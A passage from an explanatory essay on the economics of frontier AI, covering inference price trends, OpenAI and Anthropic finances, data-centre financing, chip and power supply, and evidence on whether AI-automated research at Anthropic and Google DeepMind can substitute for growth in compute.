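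In the worked example, a breakthrough of the size Altman has in mind would cut the price of the AGI run from $1 trillion to under $3 billion, if the gain equaled the 352x in Gundlach and colleagues' revised estimate for the Transformer. If such an idea is within reach, spending $1 trillion on a run with current methods would waste nearly all of the money.

Finding the idea may still take a lot of computing. MIT FutureTech points out that Frank Rosenblatt invented the perceptron, the basic unit of today's neural networks, in 1957, and that researchers discovered early versions of backpropagation, the standard way to train them, several times before the field adopted it in the 1980s. Their computers were too slow to show which ideas would work at scale. A shortage of ideas is therefore a good reason not to spend the whole budget on one enormous training run, but a weaker reason to spend less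 on experiments.

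## Whether revenue, credit and chip supply can sustain the growth

Larger budgets bring AGI closer only as long as companies can pay for them. The money comes from customers, or from investors and lenders who expect future customers to repay them. Even a company with enough money needs chips, electricity and buildings, which take time to produce.

### The falling price of using a model

How much customers spend depends partly on the price of inference. Altman claimed that using a given level of AI gets about ten times cheaper each year. As an example, he said the price per token dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, which is far more than the roughly 20-fold drop that a tenfold annual rate would produce over that period. The price per token can also mislead, because newer models often write many more tokens to answer the same question.

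*The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 paper from MIT, avoids this problem by tracking the price of running a whole test. The researchers multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged for it, using archived prices from April 2024 to October 2025. Their largest sample, for the science test GPQA Diamond, has 138 prices for 93 models. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted

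**log(price) = a + b × score + c × t**

where c is the yearly change in (log) price for models with the same score. The price of a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on a mathematics test.

Prices fell much faster for better models. They fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. For SWE-bench Verified, the researchers had too few prices to be sure of any fall.

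Some of the fall comes from competition, since a company can cut its profit margin to win customers. To remove that effect, the researchers looked only at open-weight models. Anyone can run these, so providers can't charge much more than the computing costs them. The researchers then divided that price trend by the improvement in hardware and attributed the remaining fall, roughly 3x a year, to better algorithms. If providers of open-weight models also cut their margins over those 18 months, 3x is too high.

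None of these rates applies to training. A developer can make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training, because a small model trained on much more text can match a larger one and needs less computing per answer.

### Why lower prices can bring in more money

As in the Jevons paradox, a lower price can raise total revenue if customers respond by buying much more. For example, Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used the models much more. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from token charges and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so heavier use quickly raises sales.

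Heavier use also takes more computing, and the amount per task has been rising. In the MIT data, the average cost of running a test on new models stayed flat or rose even as the cost of reaching a given score fell sharply. Newer models are often larger and write longer chains of reasoning, and running SWE-bench Verified on some of them costs thousands of dollars. Agents use still more computing because they call a model repeatedly until they finish a job. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra for that work. An expert explains in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that ten times the use costs the provider roughly ten times as much, so companies limit how much subscribers can use.

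By mid-2026 demand was outrunning supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve was growing 3–4x a year, while demand was growing about 10x. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30% in the early months of the year, even as chips improved. Providers have since got more out of their hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could do about 1.8 times as much agent work. This helps, but not enough to close the gap between supply and demand.

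### Income against costs

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* lists the main figures. The table compares these figures with two quarters of Anthropic's accounts.

| | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, Q2 2026 | Anthropic, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $13.07 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
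| Compute and infrastructure | Not listed separately | $5.6 billion | $9.9 billion |
| All operating costs | $34 billion | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$20.9 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar it earned in 2025. About half of its costs were payments to Microsoft, one of its investors. Anthropic came close to breaking even in 2026 while spending heavily on research. Forlini notes that it earned a little over two dollars for every dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter.

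Sacra calculates that this ratio fell from 2.08 to 1.72 in the third quarter, as Anthropic bought expensive computing at short notice. The operating loss for that quarter includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a scheme that matches employees' donations. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge, which grew because investors' convertible notes had become more valuable.

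Growth is slowing at both companies, though from very high rates. Anthropic's revenue was 12 times as high in the third quarter as a year earlier. It grew 144% between the first and second quarters and 47% between the second and third, a rate that would still compound to 4.7x a year. But Anthropic's computing bill rose about 75% in the same three months. If the bill continues its recent trend of growing 4x a year and revenue grows 3x a year, the bill will exceed revenue in just under two years.

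OpenAI's slowdown is sharper. Its run rate, meaning recent revenue extrapolated to a full year, tripled from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI expects to use $45 billion in cash in 2026 and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, which would last almost three years at the current pace but less if its spending keeps growing. Its operating loss reached $13.5 billion in the latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

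Two flat months at OpenAI are weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and Google and Anthropic have been winning customers. OpenAI also says that its revenue run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter. Its revenue is hard to compare with Anthropic's because, when a customer buys through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only the share it receives.

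The companies' combined run rate, which isn't affected by customers moving between them, tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. According to You and Bye, the latest surge may have come from coding agents becoming good enough for general use around the end of 2025, much as ChatGPT set off an earlier surge. In that case, revenue would keep tripling only if models kept crossing such thresholds. Revenue cannot triple every year for long, because at that rate it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years.

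### Who pays for the data centres

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so other companies usually pay the upfront cost. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI. Much of that money comes from the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services.

Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle can no longer easily cover their capital spending with the cash from their operations. Epoch AI found that from mid-2023 to early 2026, their spending grew about 70% a year and their cash 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, though Oracle had already passed that point and Microsoft would not reach it until 2028. The projection doesn't allow for income that new data centres may bring. All five companies remain profitable, because accounting rules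 spread the cost of a chip over its working life even though the company pays for it at once.

Capital spending is already putting pressure on company finances. The Next Web (2026) reports that the cash Amazon had left after capital spending fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder.

AI companies can also borrow against future revenue, at least when a stronger company shares the risk. Campbell Hutcheson's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. The largest part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years,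 and Anthropic's payments go to the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying.

Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt and wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. The difference overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the protected lenders are also repaid first. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google guaranteeing part of the rent. Hutcheson concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

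The Information reports the opposite view, that capital rather than computing is becoming the main bottleneck, citing a panel with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These smaller cloud companies have to raise large sums before they can earn anything. Both views may be right, but for different companies. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing in November, while OpenAI has struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering its target valuation.

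If Anthropic could not pay, the guarantees would leave Broadcom owing lenders up to $29 billion just as it lost a major customer. The chips that secure the loan would probably also be worth less, because demand for computing had fallen. In its November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, over twice as much as in 2025. According to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), that is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

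The Bank also put the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. Faisal (2026) explains in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* that this figure adds existing debt to leases, purchase contracts and guarantees. Many of these will cost nothing if customers keep paying, so the total is not a forecast of losses.

Investors see these companies' prospects as closely tied. On the day the report of OpenAI's flat revenue came out, CoreWeave's shares fell 12% and Nvidia's 8%, although a difficult Senate hearing for Nvidia's chief executive also contributed. Lenders are providing credit for now because they expect AI revenue to keep growing, so a long slowdown would probably make borrowing harder at the same time.

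### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

The leading AI companies use a minority of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least a million, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s was in operation worldwide. Google and Meta own about a third of all AI chips, but they use much of that capacity to serve cloud customers or select the posts and adverts people see. Google DeepMind's share is especially uncertain, with a later Epoch AI estimate ranging from 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

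This lets the leading companies expand their computing power faster than chip production grows. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled that year. A company can expand without adding to the world's chip supply by renting a rival's machines, as Anthropic did when it agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, at a cost of up to $15 billion a year.

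OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing much faster than the world's total for only a few years. Epoch AI's illustration assumes they start with 20% of the world's AI computing. If theirs grows 4x a year and the world's 3x, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI's more recent figures show that newly added capacity has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. If the world's total also grows 2.5x a year, the two companies reach 80% in three years.

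After that, they can grow only as fast as the total does. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x a year, so capital spending would have to rise about 2.7x a year (4 / 1.49) for the total to grow 4x. Spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of what the world now produces. That is why Epoch AI expects continued scaling to require an economic transformation.

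Financial analysts do not expect anything close to this. The table's spending figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. The last column is a rough calculation that starts from the tripling of world capacity in 2025. It assumes that new capacity grows in line with spending and with performance per dollar, and that nobody retires old chips.

| Year | Hyperscalers' capital spending | Growth in the world's AI computing |
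|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $416 billion | 3x |
| 2026 | $777 billion | 2.9x |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | 2.4x |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | 1.9x |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | 1.7x |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | 1.6x |

Analysts have been too cautious before. Their average forecast for 2026 capital spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, so their forecasts may be flat after 2027 only because they don't want to guess. But capital spending overstates new computing. Some of it goes to leases and power contracts for future sites and to the upkeep of old ones, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

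### Power, memory and building time

Even a company with enough money has to wait for a working data centre. In July 2026 the developer TeraWulf disclosed a 20-year lease to Anthropic for about 400 megawatts in Kentucky, which it will deliver between late 2027 and early 2028. Hutcheson points out that land is not enough without permits and a large grid connection, so Anthropic is working with several developers at once.

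AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the 300 gigawatts that Amodei projected for 2029 would cost more than $11 trillion to build. Even the 156 gigawatts that the consultancy McKinsey projects for 2030 would cost about $6 trillion.

Chipmakers also face shortages. Fast memory now accounts for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage can hold back chips that factories could otherwise finish. Physical limits have made computing more expensive and slower to arrive, but they have not yet stopped its growth, and suppliers can still expand very fast. The total computing power of the Google TPUs that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data centre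 has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year.

### If spending grows more slowly

Slower growth in spending would slow the growth of effective compute, but it would not stop progress. Even with flat capital spending, companies add new chips to their stock every year, and each year's chips are better. Developers can also train new models on the computing they already own or rent.

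The table uses the earlier example, in which AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, and is based on the assumption that training compute grows at the same rate as a company's total computing. It covers three rates: the recent 4x a year, the 1.6x a year that analysts' forecasts imply for 2030, and no growth.

| Algorithmic progress | Compute grows 4x a year | Compute grows 1.6x a year | Compute stays flat |
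|---|---|---|---|
| 2x a year | 3.3 years | 5.9 years | 10 years |
| 3x a year | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 6.3 years |
| 10x a year | 1.9 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |

A slowdown causes only a short delay if algorithms improve 10x a year, but a long one if they improve 2x. In practice, growth in computing would slow gradually, so the delay would be shorter than the one in the middle column.

AI companies could fail even if AI use keeps growing. You and Bye argue that if their combined revenue passed $300 billion and models then stopped improving, AI would still become a trillion-dollar industry as more businesses adopted it. But that could take years, and Amodei warned that a company that misjudged the timing could go bankrupt first. Competitors could also match its existing models at ever lower cost, which would make it harder to charge high prices for them.

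Evidence on scale-dependent innovations suggests that slower growth in computing might also slow algorithmic progress, which would lengthen the delay. If algorithmic progress fell from 3x to 2x a year, the wait in the example would rise from 2.8 years to 5.9, rather than to the 4.4 years from slower computing growth alone.

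## Whether automated research could replace larger budgets

AI systems already do part of the work of finding better methods. If they sped up that work enough, a company could keep improving its models without buying more computing power every year.

Roughly doubling the pace of algorithmic progress might be enough to make up for a halt in computing growth, provided that researchers could sustain that pace without more chips. In the earlier example, a company's computing grows 4x a year and its algorithms improve 3x, so its effective compute grows 12x. If its computing stopped growing, its algorithms would have to improve 12x a year to compensate. Because these gains compound, that is about 2.3 times the current pace (ln 12 / ln 3). If algorithms now improve 2x a year, the pace would have to triple, and if they improve 10x, it would have to rise by a factor of 1.6.

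### Returns to research effort

Economists often describe research with a formula like this one:

**growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β**

A is algorithmic efficiency, as in the cost identity. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, which Tadepalli calls "stepping on toes". The exponent β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. The returns to research effort are r = λ / β. If λ is 1, efficiency doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

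As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire researchers. If AI did all of it on a fixed stock of chips, R would grow in proportion to A, because more efficient AI could do more research on the same hardware. The growth rate of A would then be proportional to A^(λ − β). If r is above 1, meaning λ is larger than β, each gain in efficiency speeds up the next. If r is below 1, ideas become harder to find more quickly than AI improves at finding them, and progress slows down.

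The table shows how much this matters, assuming that λ is 1, that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months, and that better methods reduce the cost of running AI as quickly as the cost of training it.

| Returns (r) | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time to reach about 1,000x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | over 500 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 12 years |
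| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 1.7 years |

With r at 2, the formula gives infinite efficiency after less than two years, so it must break down before then.

Published estimates do not settle whether r is above or below 1. Forethought used a median of 1.2 in a 2025 model of this feedback loop, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. The range is so wide because r depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, as a rough calculation shows. When progress is steady, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If research effort, counting both staff and computing, grows threefold a year, algorithmic progress of 2x a year implies an r of 0.6, 3x implies 1, and 10x implies 2.1. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind estimates of algorithmic progress could change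 those estimates by almost a factor of ten, and any such error carries over to r.

The formula also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. In Tadepalli's model, better technology lets each unit of computing do more research and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The tasks depend on each other, so the remaining human work can hold up everything else. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds other possible bottlenecks, including shortages of data and of computing for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers.

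### Why ideas need chips

Experiments are the bottleneck that matters most for budgets. A million AI researchers could propose a million changes to a training method, but someone still has to train models to find out which changes work. A standard way to describe this is

**R = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)**

L is research labour, human and AI, and C is the computing available for experiments. The weight a sets how much labour matters. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), which measures how easily a company can replace one input with the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes L^a × C^(1−a).

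The next table gives labour and computing equal weight and shows what happens to research output when labour grows but computing does not.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labour grows 100x | Labour grows 1,000,000x |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30x | 250,000x |
| 1 | 10x | 1,000x |
| 0.5 | 2x | 2x |
| Near 0 | 1x | 1x |

If σ is below 1, extra labour on a fixed stock of chips can raise research output only up to a limit. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress eventually slows, whatever the value of r. If σ is 1 and labour's exponent is 0.55, AI can still set off accelerating progress, but only if r exceeds 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8. Both results are too pessimistic if better methods also reduce the compute that experiments need.

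*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI companies. The estimate is based on how companies change their mix of staff and computing as wages rise relative to the price of computing. If they shift heavily towards computing, the two are good substitutes.

Whether automated research could replace larger budgets depends on how computing is measured. In the baseline model, which counts all research computing, labour and computing appear to be strong substitutes. An alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments near the frontier. In that model the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing (σ) is about 0, so extra labour achieves almost nothing without extra computing.

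The difference makes sense given how companies have grown. Josh You estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about 3x a year, which looks like a large shift from staff to machines. But the cost of frontier training runs has grown about 3.5x a year, so the number of frontier-sized experiments OpenAI could afford may not have risen.

Whitfill and Wu stress that their data on research compute and wages are limited. Wages are an especially poor measure of what researchers cost, because companies now pay them largely in shares. Some developers also get computing power through partnerships with investors, perhaps not at market prices. With so little data, the paper cannot show which version is right. Some innovations show their full benefit only in large runs, which favours the frontier version. But many useful experiments don't need a frontier-sized run, and AI could get more out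 of each experiment by catching errors before it starts.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes a position close to the frontier version. In its theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI time horizons, which requires algorithmic progress to slow in the same proportion. Its empirical test supports part of the model, since time horizons rose steadily with training compute within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. But the test provides little evidence about whether researchers would stop finding better methods if they had fewer chips.

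### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on what automation has done so far comes from inside Anthropic. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

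METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gives 1.4 times.

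METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It thought other factors had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet contribute highly significantly by itself to the most important parts of training, though they saw "signs of life".

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing between capabilities and safety. Some public evidence supports the acceleration itself, but the 80% is a judgement based mostly on secret evidence.

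Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that Anthropic might have made an unusually large jump in training compute, which it could not keep repeating, or might simply have caught up with its rivals. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR, which had access to Anthropic, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. The lower figure for all developers makes the catching-up explanation harder to rule out.

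The result surprised some informed observers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for AI roughly doubling progress. On November 10 the company said it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

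### How much faster researchers would have to work

Doubling the pace of progress requires a much larger increase in the productivity of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. If training compute and better methods used to contribute equally to the growth of effective compute, and only the methods speed up, they must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for two to three times.
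2. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and computing matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the productivity gain has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

She notes that this is close to the roughly 12x that Anthropic's staff have informally reported, though such reports may not measure the same thing. A tenfold gain here means that researchers do all their work, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast, which is much harder to achieve than writing ten times as much code. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used a similar definition and judged even a fourfold gain very unlikely at the time.

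In a July 2026 note, METR estimated that doubling overall research output would take a productivity gain of about 3.5x. This is lower than Cotra's figure mainly because she requires methods to improve up to three times as fast, rather than twice. With an exponent of 0.55 for labour, 3.5x the labour gives almost exactly 2x the output, while tripling the output would take 7.4x the labour.

Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research are still rare. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two Anthropic models by randomly assigning one to each participant, who had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8x speed-up. The pilot covers only one task and does not measure how much faster people work with AI than without it, but it shows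 that newer models can still speed up work that people already do with AI.

### Who gets the credit, AI or chips

METR's statement about training compute leaves out the computing that Anthropic uses for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission matters. He uses Greenblatt's formula, in which progress is proportional to

**L^0.55 × C^0.45**

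If AI makes a company's researchers K times as productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, which makes each chip more valuable. If each additional unit of progress is worth the same amount and the price of compute doesn't change, the company earns the most by also multiplying its research compute by K. When K is 4, progress is 2.1 times as fast if research compute stays the same and 4 times as fast if it also quadruples.

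On a logarithmic scale, AI then accounts for 55% of the joint gain and the extra computing for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the whole acceleration to AI and 36% to computing, leaving 20% for other causes. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half. METR may have credited AI with the effect of the additional chips because Anthropic would not have wanted them without AI. That is a reasonable way to assign causes, but a poor guide to whether automation can replace budgets, since the company still has to buy the chips.

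The argument is weaker if computing gets more expensive as a company buys more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports Tadepalli's estimate that AI's share would reach 80% if each doubling of research compute raised the cost of the next unit about 2.5-fold. Anthropic paid significantly more for computing bought at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, but it has not published the price difference.

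A rough test using Anthropic's accounts goes against Tadepalli. Anthropic spent about $1.3 billion on computing not used for customers in the first half of 2025 and $6.5 billion a year later, a fivefold increase. Its total computing bill was already growing about 4x a year, according to You. Research compute was therefore only about 1.25 times what the earlier trend would have produced, not the four times that a fourfold gain in productivity would require. On these numbers, AI accounts for nearly 90% of the joint gain. The test is crude because Anthropic has not published an earlier trend for research compute alone and may have ordered chips in advance for AI researchers it expected to have.

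Even if AI causes most of the acceleration, the ordinary growth of research compute still matters. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold increase in compute raises research output 1.9-fold. A company that skipped one year's increase would need an additional 3.1-fold gain in researchers' productivity to make up for it, and a similar gain for every further year without growth. AI would have to provide those gains just to offset the missing compute, before it could accelerate research.

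Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding also concerns a company that can buy more computing power, so it does not show whether acceleration would continue on fixed hardware.

### What Google DeepMind found

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in Google DeepMind's own work, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the company's usual trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

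By late November the company's message had changed. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), company chief Koray Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the quality and release speed of the Gemini 4 models. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that AI agents now control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models.

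Both statements can be true, because AI may save a great deal of time on code and data while the whole process is still held up by experiments, training runs and human decisions. The situation may also have changed since the report, as Google released four Gemini 4 models in the five weeks from October 13. The October finding deserves more weight because it came from a formal assessment, while an interview about a successful product is partly advertising. Google DeepMind's experience makes it less likely that every leading company has doubled its pace, but it does not refute METR's estimate for Anthropic, which may use AI differently or have started from a slower pace.

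### The effect on demand for computing

Research by AI also requires computing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate their computing, and gives Anthropic's figures. In July 2026, AI-driven research used about 12% of the company's research compute. Anthropic spent between $4.5 billion and $6.5 billion on research compute in the first half of the year, and 12% of that would be roughly $540 million to $780 million, more than its entire computing bill for 2023. No outsider has verified the share, though Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures.

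The other 88% went to research that people still led, often with AI's help, so AI-driven research has much room to grow. Whether that growth increases total computing or takes computing from other projects depends on the company's goals. Under Greenblatt's formula, a company whose researchers became four times as productive could maintain its pace of research with less than a fifth of its previous research compute. If it wanted to go as fast as was profitable, it would instead buy up to four times as much compute.

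Anthropic chose to buy more computing power. One of its researchers, quoted by Barlark, said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code", and others described trying many more experiments at once. The formula predicts this when labour becomes cheap and computing does not.

So far, automating research has probably increased demand for computing, but only slightly, since Anthropic's spending has risen only a little faster than its earlier trend. Automation has not visibly reduced demand at any leading company. It would do so only if companies settled for a fixed pace of progress, or if AI became so good at choosing experiments that extra chips added little. Neither was true of Anthropic in 2026, when its research sped up and its computing bill grew.
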